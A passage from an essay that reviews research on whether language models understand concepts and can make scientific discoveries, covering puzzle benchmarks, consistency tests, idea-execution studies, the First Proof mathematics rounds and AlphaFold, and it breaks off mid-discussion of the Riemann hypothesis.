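Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether the example fit. A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, again halves the paper's doubled scores. By that measure, GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 7%, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, 2%. Much of the incoherence may therefore have come from answering too quickly.

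The study's main weakness is that nobody measured how well people do on the same tasks. The researchers show mistakes that no competent person would make, but some of the other questions had less clear answers. In the psychology part, for example, models had to say whether Reddit comments showed a particular bias, and two people who both understand the bias might disagree. Another objection is that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by also requiring models to judge several examples correctly, and the models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

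All seven models are now out of date. A similar gap appears in some newer tests, but its size varies widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a person knows with how well they use that information to predict or judge what the person does. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet of mouldy crisps. A model might correctly answer that the shopper doesn't know about the mould and still predict that the shopper will complain to the manager. On one benchmark, a Llama model was right about people's mental states 99.4% of the time but about what followed from them only 27.5% of the time. On a second benchmark, the largest gap was 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at predicting or judging behaviour than at identifying mental states. If the models lacked the concept of a false belief, we would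 expect them to fail on all three.

### Puzzles that get longer

In June 2025, eleven months before OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models could not reason in a general way. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another with the help of a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others must move out of its way, and afterwards they must move back on top of it. The number of moves for n disks is therefore

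M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. All the reasoning models, including Claude, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to almost zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The researchers found this surprising because following a method should be much easier than finding one.

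Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents had to cross a river without any actor meeting someone else's agent unless their own was there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the original experiment counted every answer to these versions as a failure. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small, and the program is so well known that they may have memorized it.

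Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, but most of the collapse remained. A solution for eight disks fits easily within the limit, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the three-pair river crossing, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen suggests that models sometimes cut a long answer short on purpose, which would explain a missing ending but not an illegal move near the beginning.

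*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro, supports both sides. The model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. But the length of a solution alone doesn't determine how hard a puzzle is for a model. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across the river when the boat held four, which can take 200 correct moves, and had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

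A steady rate of small mistakes can also look like a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.995, its chance of completing the tower is

- 0.995³¹ ≈ 0.86 with five disks
- 0.995²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.28 with eight disks
- 0.995¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.006 with ten disks

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with shuffled disk labels, so that a memorised solution would be wrong, and found that their accuracy matched what an accumulation of small random errors would produce. Such errors probably explain most of the models' failures. A single fixed error rate can't fully explain them, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

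The accuracy of newer models still collapses on long calculations unless they can run programs. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, set a task that can be pictured as a row of 12 lamps and a list of rules. Each rule names three lamps and gives a 1 if all three are lit. Each clue shows which lamps are lit, which rules are switched on, and whether the switched-on rules give an odd or even number of 1s. The model is given every rule except the last and must work out from 32 clues which three lamps the last one names. With 255 known rules, about half of them switched on in each clue, this takes about 4,000 small checks. The rules are random, so no model can have seen the answer before.

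| Known rules | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

An overloaded server caused four of Sol's six failures in the last row. A random guess would be right once in 220 tries, so without tools the two models did little better than chance on the longest version.

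Shojaee and colleagues would not accept the results with code as evidence of reasoning. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who lets software do the integrals in a mathematics exam, and they cite the Chinese room. But somebody else wrote the rules in Searle's room, whereas here the model had to work out a method for an unfamiliar problem and write it down exactly enough for a computer to follow. On the ability account, that is good evidence of understanding, although the model couldn't carry out thousands of steps in text without a slip. In a further test on two small models, Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in view but stopped the models from running it. The models' accuracy on the next problem was at most 0.4%.

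### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show has a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should accept. Box A had a one in three chance of holding the car, and opening box C doesn't change that, because the host can always reveal a goat. Box B therefore has a two in three chance.

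In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) attributes the improvement to online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or to developers correcting the answer by hand, rather than to better reasoning.

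To test their explanation, Collins and Thorne needed a version that nobody had discussed. They said that the few survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. In late April 2025 they put this to 20 systems:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, an older GPT-4, o3, and o4-mini at two settings
- from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and Deep Research
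- DeepSeek and DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 and Grok 3 DeepSearch
- Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and the chatbots of Meta, Mistral and Cohere

All 20 advised switching. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but none mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. Someone who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two in three chance of containing one.

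Collins and Thorne also got 14 replies from people. They rejected two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that the goat was now worth more. Collins and Thorne conclude that models only seem to get cleverer because people keep writing down their own solutions, and that "the intelligence is in the humans".

The comparison wasn't quite fair. The people had just heard the original puzzle and its solution, so they could see that the apocalypse was the one thing that had changed and infer that it was there for a reason. The models received only the new version. Two of the ten people also thought that the remaining boxes had equal chances, which is the error the original puzzle is famous for. The models avoided that error, but they didn't notice what the contestant might want, as those two people did.

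One of Collins's own trials is hard to explain with the theory. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Presumably nobody had published that version. Collins and Thorne admit that they are puzzled by how it did so. A simple explanation is that the model had learned the general principle that any sign of where the car is overrides the usual calculation.

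Collins and Thorne sensibly predict that models will soon pass the apocalypse version too, because their own paper will put the answer online. But then we couldn't tell from a later success whether the models had learned to reason better or had just read the paper, so new puzzles are needed. If people, not models, do the intellectual work, each generation of models should do about as badly as the last on puzzles that nobody has discussed. The invented worlds of *DiscoverPhysics* are a test of this kind, and the best model of spring 2026 worked out the laws of half of them. Collins and Thorne allow that machines can contribute to fields with settled rules, and might say the same of mathematics. But no text described the laws of those worlds, so their broader claim that models fail whenever they meet a new kind of question is too strong.

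### Easy questions asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is designed to find the easiest problems a model gets wrong, rather than the hardest ones it can solve, as is usual for benchmarks. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote new questions of the kind that people post online to make fun of AI. For one question, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel had failed it and at least three of four people had solved it. Each question has three variants that change details like names or colours but not the reasoning, which makes 136 families of four, or 544 questions. The researchers keep most of them secret so that developers can't train on them.

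Kelly and colleagues gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, they estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 of 16 tries, four at each of a question's four versions. The five best averaged 86% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92%. All five scored 100% when only one of the 16 tries had to be correct.

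If a model's mistakes were scattered at random, a 97% success rate would give

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The real figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

Even the steady failures rarely look like a misunderstanding of the whole task. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while hardly any failed the other three, so something about that version must have caused the failures.

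Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly miscounted objects and misjudged positions or directions. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on images. People showed the opposite pattern on a larger set of candidate questions, doing best on images and worst on mathematics and logic. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Similarly, GPT-4o once gave the cat in Schrödinger's box a 50% chance of being alive after being told that it was dead when it went in.

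These results don't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody asked the same person 16 times. The people who took the test got 91% of the original questions right on one try, after the researchers had dropped the questions that too many people failed. They would get all 16 right about 21% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 91% of the time if each person always passed or always failed a whole family. The best models could therefore be above or below the human score. The questions are also unrepresentative, because the researchers chose ones that models had failed.

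### Slips and misunderstandings

In an experiment described in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions and later saw again the ones they had got wrong. In one question, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, which puts Chicago on Ali's left. People's second answers were only moderately consistent with their first. Some of the wrong answers must have been slips, while others probably came from a mistaken idea that people kept. *CogGym* (2026) reports that a model's answers vary much less from run to run than people's answers vary from person to person. This doesn't show how consistent each person is, because two people can disagree even if each always gives the same answer.

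People who understand something can still make mistakes about it. A mathematics teacher who drops a minus sign still understands algebra, and we can tell because the teacher finds the error on a second look. A pupil who thinks −3 is greater than −2 will repeat the mistake, however much time there is. The useful test is therefore whether more time, another try or a way of keeping track of the steps corrects the mistake.

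| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Occasional wrong answers to a question that the model usually gets right | Reliability |
| Accuracy that falls as a task gets longer and recovers when the model can run code | Reliability over many steps |
| Sound reasoning from a miscounted picture | Perception |
| The familiar answer, on every try, after a change that should alter it | Understanding of that problem |
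| A correct definition with steady failure on short, clear examples | Understanding of that concept |

The last two results would still be about one problem or one concept. The models that failed the apocalypse puzzle could explain why switching doubles the chance of winning the car, so they had some grasp of the probabilities, but they missed that the contestant no longer had a reason to want the car. Collins and Thorne report one answer from each system, without repeats or rewordings, but 20 identical failures are hard to attribute to chance. Asking the models whether the contestant would rather have a goat could have shown whether they lacked the relevant knowledge or had it but didn't use it.

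On the ability account, understanding depends partly on reliability, because a model that can use a concept only half the time understands it less well than one that always can.

For scientific work, slips are much easier to deal with than misunderstandings. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Asking five times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy to 99%. But if the model has misunderstood the question, it will give the same wrong answer five times, and anyone who takes agreement as a sign of truth will trust that answer more.

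## Tests of whether models can carry out discovery

The examiners in the previous section knew the answers to their own questions. When a machine produces a result that nobody has published, and perhaps nobody knew, an examiner must first decide what to grade. The examiner can grade only the finding, for instance by checking whether a new proof is correct, or can also grade the process and give less credit to a machine that reached the finding by luck or by adapting somebody else's proof.

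### Finding something and discovering it

In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an in China found broken pieces of the Terracotta Army, but most people wouldn't call this a scientific discovery. Neil Shubin and his colleagues did make one in 2004, when they found the fossil of Tiktaalik, an animal partway between fish and the first four-legged animals. They had worked out what was missing from the fossil record and where it was likely to be, and had searched the Canadian Arctic for years.

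Many philosophers explain the difference by what the finder was capable of. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, examine three abilities that a discoverer supposedly needs:

- competence in the field, which shows in the reasoning behind the finding or in an explanation of why it matters
- awareness of the strengths and limits of that competence
- broad knowledge of the field, enough to see which problems are worth pursuing and which results are odd

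If discovery requires creativity, agency or understanding, a machine without them could transform a science without discovering anything. Duede and Friedman think we should avoid that conclusion if we can, and they offer a human counterexample. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed "scruff" on the charts from a new radio telescope. It came from a pulsar, a kind of star that nobody had observed before. She couldn't say what it was or why it mattered until her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and others had studied it, but hardly anyone doubts that she discovered the pulsar.

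This shows that someone can make a discovery without being able to explain it, but not that they can do so without competence. Bell Burnell had helped build the telescope and spent months reading its charts, so she was very good at telling a strange signal from an ordinary one.

Duede and Friedman's main machine example is stronger. It comes from FunSearch, which also found the record cap set. The problem is to pack parcels into as few boxes as possible when they arrive one at a time and each must go into a box before anyone sees the next. A standard rule called best fit puts each parcel where it leaves the least space. If one box has room for 5 kg and another for 8 kg, a 4 kg parcel goes into the first and leaves a 1 kg gap that may never be filled. After about a million rounds of proposing and checking, FunSearch produced a new rule that packs tightly but tends to avoid such gaps. The system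 had no awareness of its own limits and no broad knowledge of mathematics, but it would be odd to say that the rule simply appeared.

They propose that a discovery either reveals a gap in what people know, as the pulsar did, or bridges one, as Tiktaalik and the packing rule did. This explains well why the packing rule counts as a discovery, but it still depends partly on the process. The clay figures were as unexpected as the pulsar, so if the farmers revealed no gap, it must be because of what they did or failed to do with the pieces.

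When testing machines, it helps to score the finding and the process separately. A correct finding shows what a machine can do on the problem it was given. Evidence about the process helps to predict how it will do on other problems, because lucky guesses don't keep succeeding and a machine that borrows its method can solve only problems for which a method already exists. Weinreich also values the process because mathematicians regard doing mathematics as an end in itself and treat a paper as a certificate that its author understood something completely. A machine's proof may be correct, but it can't certify that anyone has that understanding.

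### Questions taken from research projects

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on both single steps of research and whole projects. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics started from projects that interested them and picked out 43 recurring tasks, such as predicting the product of a reaction. They assembled 1,125 questions on these tasks, writing some by hand and generating others from scientific databases.

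The best scores were 0.71 in biology, 0.60 in chemistry, 0.75 in materials science and 0.60 in physics. GPT-5, which had the top score in materials science and physics, gets 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of hard science questions. Its results also varied widely between tasks in the same field. It scored 0.85 on working out which ingredients could make a given molecule, but only 0.23 on identifying a molecule from its NMR spectrum, a record of how the molecule's atoms respond to radio waves in a magnetic field.

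The gap between the two tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Experts can't answer some of Song and colleagues' questions without software either, so a low score doesn't mean that a scientist would have done better. More worryingly, models from different companies often failed on the same questions. The leading models of four companies all gave the same wrong answers to four of the 22 questions about making a type of porous crystal, so a chemist who checked one model's answers against the others' would not have caught those errors.

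In the eight projects, people defined the possible hypotheses, supplied a program to test each one, and set a rule for choosing which to develop. The model proposed hypotheses, received their scores and proposed better ones. The projects therefore test how well a model forms hypotheses and revises them based on results. They test experimental design much less, because the simulator largely determines the experiment.

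One project was to find the metal compound whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field, out of 1.37 million candidates. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the best one within 100 suggestions. A blind search of that length would succeed with probability

100 / 1,370,000 ≈ 0.00007

But the same models answered questions about the properties of such compounds poorly. Song and colleagues conclude that a model can guide a search without knowing precisely how structure determines properties, as long as it can identify which direction to move in. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can be competent at a research task without much understanding of the subject, at least when a simulator scores every suggestion.

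Conversely, models that answered questions about chemical synthesis well often failed to produce a valid route of several steps. GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, did best on that project. A model's scores on individual steps are therefore not a reliable guide to whether it can run a project.

### Scores of newer models

All the models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. Song and colleagues saw signs of a plateau, because giving GPT-5 more time to reason hardly improved its scores. Later tests show large gains between successive models. In the invented worlds of *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 succeeded on about 1% of first attempts, its successor GPT-5.5 on 22%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 26%. Opus solved half the worlds, the figure quoted earlier, at least once in five attempts.

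GPT-5.5 predicted the motion of objects more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7, but its explanations scored slightly lower and it passed fewer worlds. Scoring only the predictions would have ranked GPT-5.5 higher.

Research questions remain harder for models than exam questions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style questions and 25% on research tasks designed to take at least three to five hours. Another model, GPT-5, marked each research task using a ten-point scheme.

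*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) includes more recent models and has 1,116 questions that require conclusions from experimental results. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 504 of them correctly, or 45%. Claude Opus 5.5's score depends heavily on how unanswered questions are marked. It gave 342 right answers and 274 wrong ones, and returned nothing for the other 500, which the scoring treats as errors. Its right answers are 31% of all the questions but 56% of those it answered.

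### Ideas before and after someone tries them

A model can also produce the hypothesis while people do the rest. In 2024 three computer scientists at Stanford University, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, recruited more than a hundred researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas or review them. The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from a language model, and they rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

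A proposal can sound original and still fail in practice, so the same team had people carry the ideas out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data but not the central method. Another 58 experts, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

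The table gives average ratings of these 43 ideas from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine's ideas dropped more in score than the human ideas on every measure, by margins too large to attribute to chance. On effectiveness, for example, the machine's ideas lost 1.88 points and the human ideas lost 0.05. Worse execution doesn't seem to be the reason, because the reviewers rated both groups about equally on code quality and on how closely the researchers followed the original idea.

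The safest conclusion is that the machine's ideas lost their early advantage. It is less clear that they ended up worse than the human ideas. If each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But four people who read the same disappointing results will tend to agree, so their reviews aren't independent. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final differences was significant.

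The study also shows how little experts can tell from a proposal. Ratings before and after the work were only weakly related in most cases, and the machine's ideas that had sounded more exciting tended to become less exciting papers. Replacing the human reviewers with models wouldn't obviously help. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), reviews by language models put too much weight on technical validity and less weight on novelty than experts do. That paper judges ideas differently, by comparing the whole range of ideas that models produce with the range in published papers.

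Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, and all the ideas were about language models and similar topics, where an experiment takes weeks. The ratings don't measure how good a current model's ideas are, but they are a reason to distrust any score for ideas that nobody has tried.

### First Proof

A result that a mathematician has proved but not yet published makes an ideal test question, because experts can check the answer and no model can have had access to it. Mathematicians set up a project called First Proof to collect such questions. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six of the ten.

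OpenAI also claimed six, using an unreleased model, but people had helped. Anthropic (2026), a competitor, points out that at least some of the prompts contained mathematical guidance. One suggested the type of argument that would solve the problem and warned which parts would be difficult. If a mathematician would otherwise have had to choose among 1,000 equally promising techniques, naming the right one supplies

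log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

and saves a search that could be a thousand times as long. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said that the company's method "leaves a lot to be desired".

First Proof ran the later rounds itself. Each system had 24 hours and no human help once it had started.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
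| Who judged the proofs | Mathematicians, in an informal discussion | About 30 expert referees | About 30 expert referees |
| OpenAI's model on its own | 6 claimed, with some hints | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | Did not take part | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

ProofCouncil, a program by an academic team, calls OpenAI's models many times, along with some from other companies, and checks their work. At the time of the June round, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) put the best result at six or seven, which shows that even experts may disagree about whether a flawed proof should pass.

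*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes the referees' comments from June, which are much more informative about the process than the scores. One problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently settled an old question about Möbius bands, which are strips of paper given a half twist and joined at the ends. He had proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide for the band not to pass through itself. For First Proof, he asked for a similar result about strips made of triangles that can change shape. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to manage this fairly quickly, but thought that someone who didn't might need years. He wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

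Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. One followed parts of it line by line, including the labels, without mentioning him. The finding deserves full credit, and the process deserves some, since the systems had to recognise that the old proof was relevant and rework it for triangles that stretch. The fourth system failed after applying Schwartz's theorem directly, although the theorem doesn't hold for such triangles. None of the successes shows that a system could have solved the original question, which had been open for almost 50 years.

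Another problem, about a quantity that spreads like heat while random noise disturbs it, had taken a group of specialists four to five weeks. ProofCouncil solved it for $313 by a different method and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless. Here the process supports the finding, because the system had no solution to adapt.

On a problem by Larry Guth, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that does not appear in the Guth paper it named. The theorem was practically the statement the model had to prove, and the model deduced the result from it in a few steps. More generally, the referees complained that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and hurried past the hardest ones, much as AlphaProof Nexus did in its failed attempts.

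### Penalties for wrong answers

The October round subtracted marks for bad proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale, which ran from −1 to 1, with zero for submitting nothing. In a simplified version where every proof gets either 1 or −1, a system whose proof is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

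marks for submitting it. That is positive only if p is above one half, so a system does best if it can tell when its own proof is probably wrong. This is a modest form of the self-awareness that some philosophers require of a discoverer.

Siege, Anthropic's entry, withheld its answers to five problems and was right on three of the other five. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, got none right. First Proof (2026) reports that every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. But a user with several conflicting proofs would still need a way to tell which to believe.

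ProofCouncil solved more problems than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but cost much more. GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten problems, or about $5 per correct solution, while ProofCouncil cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution. Citations had improved since June, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions adequately cited earlier work.

Weinreich reasonably objects that AI companies paid for a supposedly neutral test of their own products, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to First Proof and some of it went to the referees as research funding. However, the referees didn't know which system had written which proof, so they could hardly have favoured a donor, and First Proof published the proofs and reports for others to check. Weinreich also describes a single case that supports the same conclusion as the scores. Before releasing a new paper, the mathematician Ronnie Cheng gave its problem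 to an AI system called Danus. Cheng and two co-authors reported in July 2026 that Danus had produced an equivalent proof without seeing the paper.

### A drug test with five candidates

An experiment can settle whether a model's hypothesis is right, so laboratory scientists can test models on questions without known answers. In the liver experiment described earlier, two of the three drugs Co-Scientist suggested worked, and neither of the two Gary Peltz chose did.

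The experiment confirmed two of the machine's hypotheses, but luck could easily explain why it did better than Peltz. Suppose that two of the five drugs were going to work whoever had picked them. There are ten ways to choose two drugs from five, and in three of them both belong to the machine's list, so pure chance would produce this result

3/10 = 30%

of the time. Si and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier tests of machine-generated ideas, which carried out only one or two.

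The example also starts late in the research. People had already chosen the disease, developed the drugs and grown the cells. They also ran the test and decided what counted as less scarring. Co-Scientist picked out promising drugs from those that already existed. This was valuable because a laboratory can test only a few. However, success in cells is still far from a treatment for patients.

### What people supplied

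In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao writes the claim that AI can do mathematical research as a template. Whoever makes the claim must fill in which tools can do which tasks, at what expense, with how much human supervision and how often. The same questions apply outside mathematics.

| Test | Problem | Tools and labour | Filtering | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' questions | Experts picked the tasks | None beyond the question | Experts approved each question | An answer key |
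| Song and colleagues' projects | Experts set the goal | Simulators and a search loop | A fixed rule kept the best hypotheses | A measure that experts chose |
| Si and colleagues' ideas | The team set seven topics | About 100 hours of expert work per idea | The team dropped one idea as too vague | 58 expert reviewers |
| First Proof, October | Mathematicians had already solved it | Computers, and web search for some systems | Editors picked ten problems, and systems could withhold answers | About 30 expert referees |
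| Liver drugs | People chose the disease | Drugs, cells and a laboratory | Co-Scientist picked three drugs | An experiment that people ran |

The question scores show that a model can often carry out a step that someone else has isolated. The project scores show that it can also direct a search within limits set by people. The idea ratings don't show whether the model could have done the experiments, because people did them all. For the liver drugs, the only evidence of unaided ability is one good shortlist.

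First Proof comes closest to measuring a system working alone. Its *Third Batch* (2026) specifies one attempt per question with no further interaction, and the referees judged the proofs only after the systems had finished. The academic teams wrote the programs that organised the work, but GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems with little more than a prompt. The choice of problems may have counted against the machines, because in the June round the organisers tried each problem on several leading models beforehand and kept ten that none of them could solve.

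People still supplied the knowledge that a short proof existed. A mathematician working on an open problem doesn't know whether the statement is true, whether current methods can settle it or whether the proof would take ten pages or a thousand. Adamczewski and Bloom removed this help in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which gave five models 68 of Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026, with up to $300 for each problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

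The comparison with First Proof isn't exact, because Bloom chose the 68 problems partly for their difficulty and the models had to write formal proofs in Lean. But the result gives some context for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom note that companies announce their successes but seldom say how many other problems their models tried, what the attempts cost or how much people guided them. The models solved two of the 68 problems, proving theorems that nobody had proved before. This shows that a current model can sometimes, but not usually, make a mathematical discovery on its own once someone has stated the problem.

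It would be unfair to deny a machine all the help listed in the table. Bell Burnell didn't choose her field's open questions or work out the physics of pulsars alone, and mathematicians rely on referees too. The important gap is that people supplied the problem, or at least the topic, every time (first column). Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether a machine can do it.

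## Correct results that nobody understands

A machine can answer a question correctly and leave people with no idea why the answer is right. Their failure to understand the answer is poor evidence of whether the machine understands it. The network in the orbit experiment predicted the planets' motion without the law of gravity, although every physicist who looked at its predictions knew the law. A mathematician who understood a correct proof might die and leave it in a private shorthand that nobody else can read.

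### AlphaFold and protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists used to work out these shapes one at a time, usually from X-ray images of crystals, which could take years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, often about as accurately as an experiment. DeepMind trained it on more than 100,000 known structures, and it compares each protein with related ones in other species. If the amino acid at position 20 tends to change whenever the one at position 85 does, the two probably touch in the folded protein.

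AlphaFold predicts where folding ends without explaining how the protein gets there. Suppose that each of 100 links in a chain can take three positions. The chain then has

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷

possible shapes, and trying a trillion of them a second would take about 10²⁸ years. Real proteins must take some much shorter route, which a theory of folding would describe.

AlphaFold is a leading example in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in The Transmitter by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. He argues that AI is separating prediction from understanding, which went together for most of the history of science. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical spike in a nerve cell with equations in four variables. The equations predicted the shape of the spike and also explained it by showing that sodium rushes into the cell and potassium leaves more slowly.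 Zador thinks a theory feels like understanding when it is compressed enough to run in one's head. An AI system can hold much more than a person can, so its internal model can be far too big for that.

He doubts that the public would miss the understanding. The United States spends over $50 billion a year on its two main science agencies, about 250 times the roughly $200 million it spends on its arts endowment, so taxpayers are presumably not paying for science because it is beautiful. He still wants understanding because it is useful. He points out that Newton's law of gravity can get a rocket to the moon, but the orbit network's predictions can't.

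This is a good reason to look for laws, but the orbit experiment showed that something was missing from a network, whereas the complaint about AlphaFold is that people don't understand its results. The two are connected in practice, because researchers can find a theory inside a network only if the network contains one. AlphaFold may not contain much of a theory, since the version that made it famous often predicts nearly the same shape after a mutation known to stop the protein folding properly.

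People can also understand one thing better without understanding another. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, recommend a notion of "pragmatic understanding", which comes in degrees and means using one's knowledge and tools reliably for scientific aims. They recall that astronomers who relied on simulations were once accused of not doing real theory, a charge hardly anyone makes now. By this standard, AlphaFold has improved biologists' understanding of many particular proteins much more than their understanding of how proteins fold. Someone who can see a pocket in a protein's surface, for example, can start designing a drug to fit it.

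### The Riemann hypothesis and its proof

The mathematical version of an unexplained prediction is a correct proof that nobody can follow. The most famous example concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get bigger. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an easy version of the hypothesis: the number of primes up to n is very close to what we would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. For n = 1,000,000, these probabilities add up to about 78,627, and there are 78,498 primes. The difference is 129, well below √n, which is 1,000. The hypothesis is that for some fixed number C,

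|number of primes up to n − Σ 1/ln x| ≤ C √n ln n

however large n gets, where the sum runs over x from 2 to n.

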